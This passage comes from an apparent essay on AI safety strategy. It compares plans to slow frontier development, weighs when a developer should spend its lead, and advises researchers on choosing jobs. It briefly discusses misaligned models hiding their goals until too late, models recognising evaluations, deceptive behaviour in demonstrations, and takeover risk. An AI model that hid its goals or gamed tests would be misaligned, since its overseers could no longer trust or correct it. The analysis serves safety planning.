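Kokotajlo doubts that a few months would be enough, even with expert AI help. Developers may have to stop several times and restart training with a different design. A capable, misaligned model might also hide its goals until it was too late to correct them, so researchers couldn't rely on finding and fixing faults as they went. He thinks even a decade would probably be too short for human researchers alone. He finds it plausible that a few years would be enough with a billion trustworthy AI researchers thinking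 a hundred times as fast as people. He still puts the chance of catastrophe under Plan A at roughly 15 per cent.

Astral Codex Ten gives several reasons to end the delay in 2040, even though time is valuable. Arms agreements tend to break down, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. A government that hid 1.5 per cent of its chips might build a dangerous system with them after a little more than a decade. Better chips and methods would eventually let small groups train such systems on equipment that nobody could track. Other dangers, such as engineered pandemics, also continue during the delay.

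### Objections to Plan A

In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, thezvi accepts that anyone who expects superintelligence to be decades away should reject the plan. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, is unsure how fast AI will advance. He suggests that both camps agree now on warning signs, such as unemployment above 25 per cent, and consider a slowdown if enough of them appear. Thezvi likes the idea but doubts that anybody would keep to such an agreement, because people have ignored earlier red lines almost without noticing. Governments could at least develop inspection equipment before this disagreement is settled, since owning it doesn't commit them to a slowdown.

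The economist Maxwell Tabarrok asked what a pause in 2023 could have taught anyone about making Anthropic's Mythos model safe. Larsen replied that Plan A lets AI advance quickly to the level of top human experts and pauses only there. This answers his question well. Tabarrok also argued that customers want aligned products, so companies will make them anyway. That may well be true of failures that customers notice, but customer demand gives companies little reason to check whether a model will stop behaving well once it no longer has to.

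Many critics think either the United States or China would refuse a deal. A commentator called Yishan expects China to accept equality with the United States in AI but never a permanent second place. This is a serious problem for the scenario, which gives the United States 35 per cent of the world's computing power and robots and China 20 per cent. Thezvi suspects that if Yishan is right, there may be no deal both countries would sign. But he points out that months of lockdown and trillions of dollars in government payments seemed impossible in January 2020, shortly before they happened.

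One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement doubted that private companies would survive in such a world, arguing that the government would take them over if politicians came to believe that AI could decide the balance of power. The scenario doesn't cover that possibility.

The technology writer Ramez Naam objects that Plan A would violate at least the spirit of constitutional protections for speech and privacy. He calls the plan a recipe for authoritarianism and favours outside audits. Thezvi replies that limits on computing power are far less oppressive than the worst governments of the last century, and that Naam offers no alternative if superintelligence really is close. Naam's worry, like Bostrom's about coercion, grows more serious the longer a slowdown lasts. The plan is designed to finish before inspectors would have to police ordinary equipment.

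Tom Davidson worries about the overhang, or "dry tinder", that would be left if the deal collapsed after years of chip production. To address this, the project would put the new chips where a rival could destroy them. China would build its new data centres in Canada and the United States would build its own in Mongolia, each within easy reach of the other's military. This might deter cheating, but it is probably the part of the plan that would be hardest to win support for. One critic couldn't imagine Canadian voters accepting Chinese data centres that were put there because Canada was a soft target.

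Publishing research could also weaken the plan. If somebody found a far more efficient training method, everybody would soon have it. The scenario is meant to limit this risk by having most progress come from larger training runs, which governments can stop. But researchers would still be free to look for better methods, and over five years, thousands of them could well find something important.

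The economic forecasts drew some of the sharpest criticism. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute doubted that an economy could grow 50 per cent in one year, as it does in the scenario. Thezvi also finds the projections optimistic, but argues that the case for slowing down holds even if growth is much weaker. That seems right for the risk of AI takeover. But the plan relies more on growth to pay for the large dividends that maintain public support after most people lose their jobs.

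In August, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* revised the order of events, suggesting that the United States might regulate its own companies first and seek an international agreement later. Slower American progress would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to copy or steal.

One of the project's proposals would make companies use at least 70 per cent of their computing power to serve customers and 25 per cent for safety research. Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, so the proposal would have companies publish the work done with the safety share. A company that passed off capability research as safety research would then pay the whole cost and share the results with its rivals. Companies might respond by leaving their best methods out of the safety experiments, which would make the experiments less useful.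 The project therefore suggests starting with a safety share of about 5 per cent and allowing some exceptions to publication.

### When to spend a short lead

A company in Plan C has a lead of a few months, which it can use only once. The AI Futures Project has a rough roadmap for this case, based mainly on Greenblatt's and Larsen's ideas. In this roadmap, the company keeps increasing its models' capability until they are just capable enough that a handoff would work if they were also aligned. It then pauses and uses most of its lead to make them trustworthy.

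The reason for waiting is that stronger models are more useful to safety researchers, both as assistants and as things to study. Suppose, using invented figures, that AI help makes safety research 1.5 times as fast now and ten times as fast at the handoff level. A four-month pause would then be worth six months of unaided research now, but 40 months at the handoff level. Going beyond that level would add danger without adding much research, because people would have to check the work of systems they understood even less.

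An earlier pause makes sense if models would become too dangerous to work with before they reached the handoff level. A company with an unusually long lead also has time to pause more than once. If a rival advances mainly by stealing the leader's models, slowing down early uses up very little of the lead.

A later pause makes sense if researchers trust their alignment method to work on stronger models, or if the models' limited ability holds back the research more than people's limited capacity to check it does. A safety team in Plan D may have to wait for stronger models to help it finish the most basic preparations if its company won't stop.

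The company can't spend its whole lead before the handoff, because the AI systems that take over still have to align their successors while rivals catch up. Let L be the lead in months, M the time from the handoff level to superintelligence at full speed, and τ the alignment tax, as a share of that time. The careful company finishes first if its pause is shorter than

L − τ × M

If a developer has a six-month lead and ten months of work left, and its alignment method adds 20 per cent to that time, the method uses two months of the lead and the developer can pause for up to four. If the method adds 60 per cent, it uses the whole lead and the developer can't pause at all. If the method added almost no time, the developer could pause for nearly all of its lead, and could probably also persuade rivals to adopt the method. Otherwise, it might need governments to require them to.

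Greenblatt and Larsen don't expect companies to follow the roadmap. They think companies will probably continue past the right stopping point, then drift into a handoff because people can no longer keep up with the AI systems. The project calls Plan C bad even with a deliberate pause, though better than Plan D. In its scenario, safety teams are too small, too rushed and too optimistic about their own work. Estimates of the takeover risk in Plan C range from about 20 per cent (Greenblatt) to about 70 per cent (Larsen and Kokotajlo), so the disagreement is more about what a few months can achieve than about whether more time would be better.

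### Slowing early or late

Governments face much the same choice about timing. The AI Futures Project argues that time gained late in the process is worth more, because going too fast is more dangerous then and better AI systems are available to help. A fixed limit on computing power for capability research gains most of its time early, while models are still fairly weak. A rule that companies may do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier would gain more of its time late, as would Amodei's much shorter waiting period.

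But slowing early may use up less of a lead. Suppose rivals depend on the leader's models and ideas, so that a month's slowdown by the leader also slows them by a fraction φ of a month. The leader loses only 1 − φ months of its lead. By giving up one month, it can therefore slow down for

1 ÷ (1 − φ)

months. If φ is 0.8, that is five months. If rivals become independent later on and φ falls to zero, the same sacrifice gains only one month. A late month would have to be worth more than five early ones to justify waiting. With the invented speeds above, it is worth nearly seven, so waiting would still be slightly better. Better protection against theft would lower φ and strengthen the case for waiting.

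A promise to slow down later is also easy to break, because by then the company would have more money at stake and its rivals might be closer. If a late month of delay were worth seven early ones but the company had only a one-in-ten chance of pausing when the time came, an early month would be the better choice. Fudenberg and Koh's model also supports starting early, before firms are too far past the safety threshold to stop racing.

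Some preparations also need to start early. Astral Codex Ten estimates that devices for checking what goes on in a data centre would take one to two years to develop. Diplomats need time to negotiate, and AI systems may not speed them up much. If governments began only when AI was about to automate its own development, they could spend most of the valuable late period preparing.

Pausing very late can add risk, as it does at the end of Gan's scenario, because the existing models may already be able to take over. The best time to slow down is therefore somewhat before the most capable systems appear. But nobody knows when that will be, so a careful planner would probably slow down a little early and keep most of the available delay for later.

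### A halt instead of a slowdown

Nate Soares thinks Plan A would fail if governments carried it out as written. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has turned from technical research towards arguing for a halt. In a comment that thezvi quotes, Soares expects people who use AI systems to work on alignment to settle on wrong answers. He thinks the honest conclusion would probably be that nothing like today's methods can produce a safe superintelligence, but that people would be unlikely to accept this and would push on.

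Soares prefers Plan S, in which governments shut down frontier development. If current methods are a dead end, researchers would need a different approach, and finding one could take decades. He nevertheless calls AI 2040 the best concrete description of a good future that he has seen. He thinks that trying Plan A might produce evidence alarming enough to persuade leaders to shut development down.

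The project's own version of Plan S bans large training runs and research into better algorithms but lets people keep using existing models. Computer scientists come to treat AI research much as biologists treat human cloning, and progress becomes at least ten times slower. The project team is sympathetic to Plan S and thinks it might even be better than their own Plan A. It is also simpler, so it would be harder for inexperienced regulators to bungle. They still prefer Plan A because they think a halt could plausibly collapse within a decade or so, and by then researchers would have learned less about alignment from studying only weaker models.

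The choice depends on how long a deal can last and how hard alignment is. The table compares Plan A's agreement, which has to last 11 years, with a halt that has to last 30. It assumes that the deal has the same chance of collapsing every year and that a collapse leads to failure. The last column shows how likely Plan A's research must be to succeed for the two plans to be equally good, as a share of the chance that research during the halt would succeed.

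| Chance of collapse each year | Deal lasts 11 years | Deal lasts 30 years | Success rate Plan A needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 74% | 83% of the halt's |
| 3% | 72% | 40% | 56% |
| 5% | 57% | 21% | 38% |
| 10% | 31% | 4% | 14% |

Suppose a 30-year halt would have a 90 per cent chance of producing a reliable alignment method, but the deal has a 3 per cent chance of collapsing each year. Plan A is then better if its research would have more than a 50 per cent chance of success. Kokotajlo thinks alignment is probably solvable if people carry out Plan A really well. Soares seems to put the chance much lower, and on his view even a fragile halt could be better.

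The difference between the two plans matters less for the next few years than for the 2030s. Both need governments to locate the world's AI chips and stop large training runs, so a supporter of either could work on inspection today. Their supporters would disagree when governments had to decide whether to let training resume.

### Keeping a careful developer ahead

Some people who worry about takeover want a careful company to build the most powerful AI systems before anyone else. Redwood Research's *Planning for extreme AI risks* sets out a plan for a fictional company, Magma, whose only goal is to reduce the risk that AI systems or people seize power, even if that means doing dangerous things. The justification is that the world is already dangerous, and if governments won't act and rivals won't wait, a company that refuses to build strong models leaves the decisions to people who care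 less about that risk.

The plan has a clear place in Greenblatt's scheme, because Plan C needs a careful company in the lead. If the leader doesn't care, the world gets Plan D, which on his figures is 25 points more dangerous. Suppose that some staff make it ten percentage points more likely that the careful company leads, and that it would really spend its lead on safety 60 per cent of the time. They lower the overall risk by

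0.1 × 0.6 × 25 = 1.5 points

If they also bring dangerous models forward by three months, and each lost month adds half a point of risk, as in the earlier example, the whole gain disappears. The calculation also depends on an honest estimate of whether the company would stop when stopping meant giving up a lot. Its staff are badly placed to make that estimate because they have a strong motive to believe their employer is the careful one.

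An American company can face pressure to hurry even when it leads. In the AI 2040 version of Plan C, the leading company pauses, but its competitors catch up and China closes in. The companies then assure the president that they can use a fifth of their computing power for safety and stay ahead. They resume, and AI systems begin to improve themselves.

A large lead is also dangerous even if the company solves alignment, because a few people could end up controlling systems that nobody else can match. The AI Futures Project fears that a chief executive or president might use them to become a dictator, which is one reason Plan A lets other companies and countries catch up. Keeping a careful developer ahead makes more sense if it also lets outsiders see how it trains its models and gives governments a way to stop it, but both measures would reduce its lead.

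## Where an individual researcher should work

Someone choosing a job usually has only three or four real options. The right choice depends on how well the person would do each job, how much harm they might do by accident, and who would do the job otherwise. A sensible choice for one person can therefore differ from the best division of effort for society.

### Comparing the jobs on offer

A researcher can start by listing the employers that would hire them now or after a few months' preparation. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research* gives some quick tests of fit. A strong software engineer can apply straight away for jobs helping with experiments. Someone who could get into a top-ten doctoral programme in machine learning is on track to lead research, and a very strong background in mathematics or theoretical computer science suits theoretical work.

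Plenty of people who pass none of these tests would still be useful. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, told Qureshi (2026) that many of the organisations it surveys are short of operations staff, who handle management, hiring and accounts. He also named communications and policy, and thought newcomers could get into such jobs within a couple of months.

The person should then ask what would happen if they turned each job down. Applicants to AI companies sometimes argue that taking a harmful job does no damage because somebody else would do it anyway. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) calls this argument weak. An employer that makes an offer probably expects the person to do the job better than the runner-up, and doing harmful work better can cause more harm. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that the companies are short of talent, so a recruit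 may add to the workforce instead of displacing anyone.

A simple formula puts these points together:

net good per year = g − h − c × v

Here g is the good the person would do in the job and h the harm. The chance that the employer would otherwise hire someone else is c, and v is how much more good that other person would do there than in whatever they'd do instead. (The runner-up for an alignment job will often take another alignment job, which makes v smaller than it first looks.)

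We can measure impact in years of work by an average alignment researcher. By the earlier break-even calculation, in a field of 600 with three years left, delaying everyone by a day is worth about 3.3 such years, and losing a day does an equal amount of harm.

Researchers can guard against bad estimates by preferring work that would be useful in several futures, at least when the estimated totals for their options are close. For the same reason, they can write down a date for reconsidering, and the evidence that would change their minds, before colleagues and salary make leaving harder.

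### A machine-learning researcher

Ruth is a hypothetical researcher with a strong record in machine learning and four job offers. All the figures are guesses of the kind she would have to make herself.

| Job | g | h | c | v | Net good per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment team at a frontier company | 3 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Independent evaluation group | 2.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.8 |
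| Pretraining team at the same company | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | −0.8 | −0.4 |
| Public campaign for a slowdown | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.1 |

Ruth's own work would do the most good on the company's alignment team, even after allowing for capability spillover that brings dangerous models about two hours closer each year. But the company would probably hire another good researcher if she declined, while the evaluation group has more trouble filling its posts, so she adds more there. This hiring difficulty seems realistic. According to Todd, the evaluation group METR has about 30 potentially valuable projects and enough staff for one or two a quarter. At that rate, the list would take about four to seven and a half years.

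The result depends on the company's chance of finding someone else. If that chance is 40 per cent instead of 80, the alignment job is worth 2.1, more than the job at the evaluation group. The two jobs are equal at 60 per cent. Ruth can estimate that chance by asking how long the post has been open, and whether the team would hire both her and the runner-up if it could.

If Ruth turned down the pretraining job, someone else would take it, but her taking it would still do some harm because she is better at the work than the next candidate. Some people take such jobs anyway to learn skills they can use for safety later. An anonymous adviser quoted by 80,000 Hours said that around 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS in 2021, so one more would hardly matter, while a future leader in AI safety might gain a lot from the experience. 80,000 Hours is wary of this reasoning because people can use it to excuse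 unethical work, but it doesn't rule out taking such jobs. The bigger problem for Ruth is that two years in pretraining would leave her about 4.3 units behind where two years at the evaluation group would, so to be worth it, the training would have to make her a much better safety researcher afterwards.

80,000 Hours suggests avoiding work that mainly speeds up progress towards transformative AI. That includes sales, marketing and fundraising, unless the person trusts the company enough to want it to succeed. In 2024 it thought larger training runs sped up progress the most, and fine-tuning afterwards did so less. This difference has probably shrunk, since reinforcement learning after pretraining now makes agents much more capable.

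If Ruth joins the evaluation group, she might decide in advance to look for another job at the end of 2027 if no developer has by then changed a training or release decision because of the group's tests.

### A policy analyst

Owen, also invented, has worked on technology legislation and understands how developers train models. His best job depends on whether Congress seriously considers a frontier AI bill in 2027, which he thinks is 30 per cent likely. The figures below use the same unit as Ruth's and already account for harm and for what the next candidate would have done in the job.

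| Job | If Congress takes up a bill | If it does not | Average at 30% | Average at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical adviser to a committee | 6 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Testing and verification standards at a government institute | 2.5 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Public campaigner | 4 | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Retraining as an alignment researcher | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The estimate of six units for the adviser's job is more modest than it sounds, because Owen would reach it if his work had a 3 per cent chance each year of adding 60 days of delay. Advising the committee is the best job if his own estimate of the chance of a bill is right, but the government institute is better if that chance is below about 20 per cent.

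He may still reasonably choose the institute. He has a motive to overestimate the 30 per cent figure, because a bill would make his favourite job important. Uncertainty about the figure would not matter by itself if 30 per cent were his best average guess. The standards would also be useful to evaluators inside companies and to negotiators of an international agreement, and he gives up only 0.4 units a year by making the safer choice.

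If he takes the committee job, he could plan to move to the institute if no committee has begun to debate a text by the end of June 2027. Retraining as a researcher is a poor option on either view, because he would spend much of the available time becoming an average one.

### Whether researchers should become advocates

By Ruth's figures, campaigning is slightly harmful, though many supporters of delay would dispute that. Thomas Larsen, Akash Wasil and Olivia Jimenez urged researchers to work on buying time. Jan Kulveit replied that anyone their post persuaded was probably a poor fit for that work. He thought a promising strategist would have discovered the importance of AI strategy earlier and would not have ignored the people already working on it. He wanted more people who understood both the technical and strategic problems, and feared an influx of people who understood neither.

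Taken literally, Kulveit's test would disqualify anyone who changes their mind after hearing a good argument. His worry about ignorance is more useful. Someone like Ruth could check whether she can explain what an existing bill would require and why its most thoughtful opponents dislike it. If she can't, she could start by working under someone experienced instead of launching her own campaign.

Max Clarke thought a failed attempt to buy time could also prevent later cooperation with machine-learning researchers. He had seen some of them express disdain for people who seemed to be slowing them down. By contrast, he argued, a failed alignment project leaves the world about where it would have been if the researcher had worked in web development instead.

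Clarke also suggested that one campaigner's failure can cancel the work of others. If 20 alignment researchers each have a 5 per cent chance of a breakthrough, the chance that at least one succeeds is 64 per cent. If 20 campaigners each have a 5 per cent chance of a blunder that makes legislators stop listening to all of them, the chance that nobody blunders is 36 per cent. One mistake rarely does that much damage in politics, but the example shows why a careless volunteer may be more dangerous in advocacy than in research.

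A forum user called RobertM doubted that research was the safer choice. Quite a few advances in capability, he said, had come from work that began as alignment research, and he arguably counted OpenAI itself as an example. Clarke partly agreed, and admitted that he struggled to focus on ideas that would help alignment without also helping capability. RobertM still thought campaigners would have more trouble working out whether their efforts were helping. A researcher can also decide not to publish a dangerous finding, whereas a campaigner can't take back a speech. (A researcher at an AI company has less choice, since the employer will see the finding.)

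The alignment researcher John Wentworth later pressed Larsen on whom he wanted to persuade, and of what. Somebody selling software to hospitals, he said, should find out who decides what each hospital buys and talk to that person, not advertise to everyone. By the same logic, a person seeking a law should identify who would draft it, who holds the swing votes and who would enforce it. Wentworth thought this accounted for 80 per cent of the value, and that spreading general concern among laboratory staff achieved little for the effort.

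Larsen largely agreed, but he also wanted ordinary staff to take the danger seriously because outsiders can't foresee which decisions will matter. He imagined a junior employee who notices during a training run that a model is rapidly becoming superhuman. The employee stops the run and tells the company's leaders, who warn their main rival, and both companies stop scaling up.

Wentworth doubted that concern alone would have this effect in a large organisation. If a company rewards teams for releasing products that pass a safety test, the teams will learn to pass the test, even if every member is worried. He thought a promise not to publish capability advances would be easier to keep, because anyone can see when a company breaks it.

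When they spoke, Larsen believed that OpenAI had about 100 employees, and Wentworth conceded that someone could talk to all of them. With more than 11,000 people now at the four leading companies, Wentworth's narrower approach looks more practical. One reader objected that powerful people are harder to reach and more guarded, and that conversations with ordinary researchers are good practice. Owen could talk to both groups. His list of powerful people might have only three names, such as the lawyer drafting a waiting period for new models and two undecided senators, but he would probably make a better case to them after trying it on engineers.

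### MIRI's move into policy

MIRI, where Soares works, made the switch as an organisation. It began a new programme of alignment research in 2017, and in December 2020 Soares wrote that the programme had "largely failed". After two years of looking for alternatives, it made policy and communications its main priorities in 2023 (MIRI, 2024). It aims for an international agreement to halt progress towards AI that is smarter than people.

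MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) gives two reasons. MIRI had become more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful about agreements between governments. The hope came largely from how people reacted in 2023. Yudkowsky's article calling for a shutdown was the most visited page on TIME's website for a week, and Senator Chuck Schumer opened a forum on AI by asking guests for their probability of doomsday. This is some evidence against Clarke's fear, since a very blunt message had not stopped the public or politicians from listening.

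MIRI shifted to policy work, which it still thought was very unlikely to save humanity, because every other plan it knew of seemed even less likely to work. Comparing plans this way is right, but MIRI's answer depends on its unusually low opinion of current alignment research and on its own disappointing results. A team whose research is going well could make the same comparison and decide to continue.

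One reader of the strategy update thought MIRI was giving up too early. By this reader's count, only 10 to 20 people had tried to develop an original approach to alignment, and many of them shared the same assumptions. Scientific progress can look hopeless until somebody finds the right concept, as with special relativity. Another reader worried about MIRI's credibility. If MIRI told everybody that alignment was extremely hard and the field then seemed to make progress, the public might stop believing it about anything else, even if the progress was an illusion. The automated researchers' results of 2026 are the sort of progress that could cause this problem. A MIRI employee replied that MIRI does make other arguments, but that the one about the difficulty of alignment is honest and central to its case. Without it, the employee would be much less keen on government intervention.

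Anyone joining an advocacy group should also consider how bluntly it speaks in public. In its communications strategy, MIRI (2024) rejects advice to be more diplomatic. It says that many people at other organisations agree with it in private but water down their views in public. It accepts that its bluntness may lose it invitations for a while. Someone like Owen, who hopes to advise legislators from both parties, might find that job harder to get after a year of saying in public that AI will kill everyone. Other people may be more persuasive because they have said what they think.

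MIRI needed about three years to judge its research programme and more than two to settle on a replacement. It could withstand this delay, and by the end of 2024 it was starting several new teams with enough money for about two years, according to its year-end update (MIRI 2024). An individual who expects dangerous AI within three years would want to decide much faster.

### Work that serves both aims

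Lisa Thiergart, then at MIRI, disagreed with its new priorities in a note to the strategy update. She thought research was still MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term, and wanted more research that would support regulators, such as working out which measurements a safety standard should use. She expected technical arguments to persuade government scientists and laboratory leaders more than public campaigning would. MIRI's later communications strategy lists technical governance research among its priorities, so MIRI seems to have accepted part of her argument.

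Advice of this kind can help with both aims, because a good standard could make companies use safer methods and wait until they can meet it. But a bad standard might be worse than none, because officials could adopt a test that companies learn to pass without making their models safer, and then be reluctant to revise it. Advisers can also lose their independence. 80,000 Hours warns that governments and outside evaluators may hesitate to hire someone who still owns shares in an AI company, so a researcher leaving one may need to sell their shares first.

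Evaluations have a similar double use. Alignment researchers need tests to find out whether their methods work, and a bad result gives a company or regulator a reason to stop. But a model may recognise the test, as Astra often did, or developers may train models to pass it. Wentworth suggested keeping tests secret and rewarding people who find new failures, though he expected all such measures to leak. A company may also release the model whatever the result. Ruth's group could reduce that risk by getting the company to agree beforehand which results would prevent a release.

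Demonstrations show a model doing something dangerous in controlled conditions, such as deceiving its supervisors. They give researchers a failure to study and legislators something more vivid than an argument. MIRI supports this work but has chosen not to do it, partly because it thinks the most worrying capabilities can't really appear in a demonstration until it is too late. A contrived demonstration can also backfire if journalists discover how much the researchers had to steer the model. It seems better for researchers to disclose the steering from the start, even if that makes the story less dramatic.

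Verification tools let outsiders check what happens in a data centre or which model a company is using. They are mainly useful for delay, since rivals need to check one another's promises, but they also help safety staff who need a reliable record of what a model did. In 2024 MIRI asked governments and laboratories to build an "off-switch", meaning the agreements, controls and procedures needed to halt dangerous AI development if they decided to. This work is useful preparation under almost any of Greenblatt's plans. But the tools may go unused because no government wants them, or they may give false confidence if developers find a way to train models with too few chips for inspectors to notice.

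Ruth and Owen are both good candidates for this work, and would probably do it better together. Kulveit wanted people who understood both problems, and a team can understand both even if no single member does.

### Leaving a laboratory or staying

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that the frontier companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that his post drew more than 125 million views. He left after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, so it is hard to accuse him of promoting the company for money.

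Coxon also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor. His resignation is therefore evidence of what he expects competition to do, and much weaker evidence of misconduct so far. He wants companies to coordinate and thinks that even a temporary pause in improving capabilities might be necessary.

Researchers had resigned with similar warnings before. This time, important staff still at Anthropic publicly endorsed the warning, which was new according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, said Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. His admission carries more weight because he is responsible for the work.

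*AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention to AI risk in the following days. Company heads called for a slowdown in the same period, so nobody can tell how much of the surge Coxon caused. Later resignations will probably get less attention. The next month David Robinson, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, left and argued that the company's culture of trial and error was too dangerous for such systems. He wanted safeguards like those in aviation and nuclear power, according to Business Today's *'Not nearly careful enough'*.

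How much a resignation sets back alignment research depends on the researcher's job. Coxon worked on pretraining, so his departure took nothing away from alignment research. In spring 2024 several senior safety staff left OpenAI, reportedly after it failed to give them computing power it had promised. OpenAI then dissolved their team. Their protest was informative, but it left fewer people at OpenAI to do safety work.

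80,000 Hours thinks some safety jobs at frontier companies are among the most valuable anywhere. Staff there can study stronger models with more computing power, and can talk to the people who will use their methods. They also have some influence over their employer. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* says that OpenAI made commitments about its political activities after employees raised concerns. In 2023 a threat by employees to leave helped Altman regain control after the board had dismissed him. That shows how much power staff have when they act together, although on that occasion they used it to help the chief executive defeat his overseers. (80,000 Hours discloses that a co-founder of its largest funder is married to Anthropic's president.)

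The forum post *Several promising software engineers have asked me* argues against taking these jobs on the grounds that no laboratory has a workable approach to aligning AI that is smarter than people, and that one more researcher is unlikely to improve the odds much. A researcher who did find something important might also be barred by contract from sharing it outside the company. Applicants can check this last point by asking what their team has published recently and who approves publication.

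Leaving a company when it behaves badly is much harder than planning to. Shares that vest over several years reward people for staying, and colleagues who believe in the company make its choices seem normal. Until May 2024, OpenAI also used financial incentives to get departing staff to promise not to criticise it. 80,000 Hours advises employees to keep some savings, spend time with people whose income doesn't depend on the company, and notice if their job changes. It has heard of companies encouraging applicants for safety roles to try out for other roles.

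People who leave an AI company can still use what they learned there. Jade Leung led governance work at OpenAI before becoming chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute, and Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project. 80,000 Hours chose these examples because they went well, so they are weak evidence of how a typical departure turns out. But they suggest that someone considering resigning should look for the next job before writing a public post about leaving.

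### Short or long timelines

A researcher's plan also depends on when AI systems will take over AI research. Todd told Qureshi that some of the forecasters with the best records see about a 10 per cent chance of this beginning in 2026. Jack Clark of Anthropic gives a 60 per cent chance by the end of 2028. These forecasts don't necessarily mean that everyone should choose the work that will produce results soonest.

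*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, questions this. It compares worlds in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. On the shortest timeline, takeover is more likely and fewer people are working to prevent it, so each of them can probably reduce the risk by more. But preventing a takeover is worth less if the future then goes badly for some other reason. Two Forethought researchers estimated how good the future would be without a takeover, on a scale where 1 is close to the best possible.

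| Full automation by the end of | First researcher | Second researcher |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

Fast change makes it easier for a few people to seize power, which lowers the figures for 2027. The figures for 2045 are low mainly because authoritarian governments are more likely to be in charge. The two researchers' figures differ by a factor of three to five, but both rate the 2035 future about 30 to 50 per cent higher than the 2027 one. Assuming the two timelines are equally likely, working on the short one is better only if the person can reduce takeover risk by at least 30 to 50 per cent more there than in the 2035 one.

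Forethought thinks experienced people who can start immediately probably meet this condition, but that funders should focus nearer to 2035, because by then their money will have had longer to grow and there will be more good projects to support. The effective altruism community has grown by 10 to 25 per cent a year, and eight more years at that rate would multiply its resources by two to six.

The likelihood of each timeline can change which one a researcher should plan for. Suppose Ruth could reduce the risk twice as much on the 2027 timeline as on the 2035 one, and success in 2035 is worth 1.4 times as much. She should plan for 2027 if the two timelines are equally likely, but for 2035 if that one is twice as likely, because 2 × 1.4 is more than 2. A second-year student who can contribute almost nothing by the end of 2027 should plan for 2035 in either case. Todd similarly argues that a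 new graduate and a senior official should time their work differently.

Some choices are good on only one timeline. Outreach to students, support for junior politicians and building up AI safety research in China take years to have an effect, while detailed plans that use existing techniques are most valuable if little time is left. Forethought warns that people can't always postpone the slow projects until they know which timeline they are on, so somebody has to start them now.

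The estimates are very rough. Forethought says the same researchers might have ranked the futures differently on another day, and that the general point about counting the value of the future matters more than the numbers. For someone like Ruth, the evaluation job avoids much of the problem, because her tests would be useful within months if AI research is about to be automated, and she could train other evaluators if it isn't.
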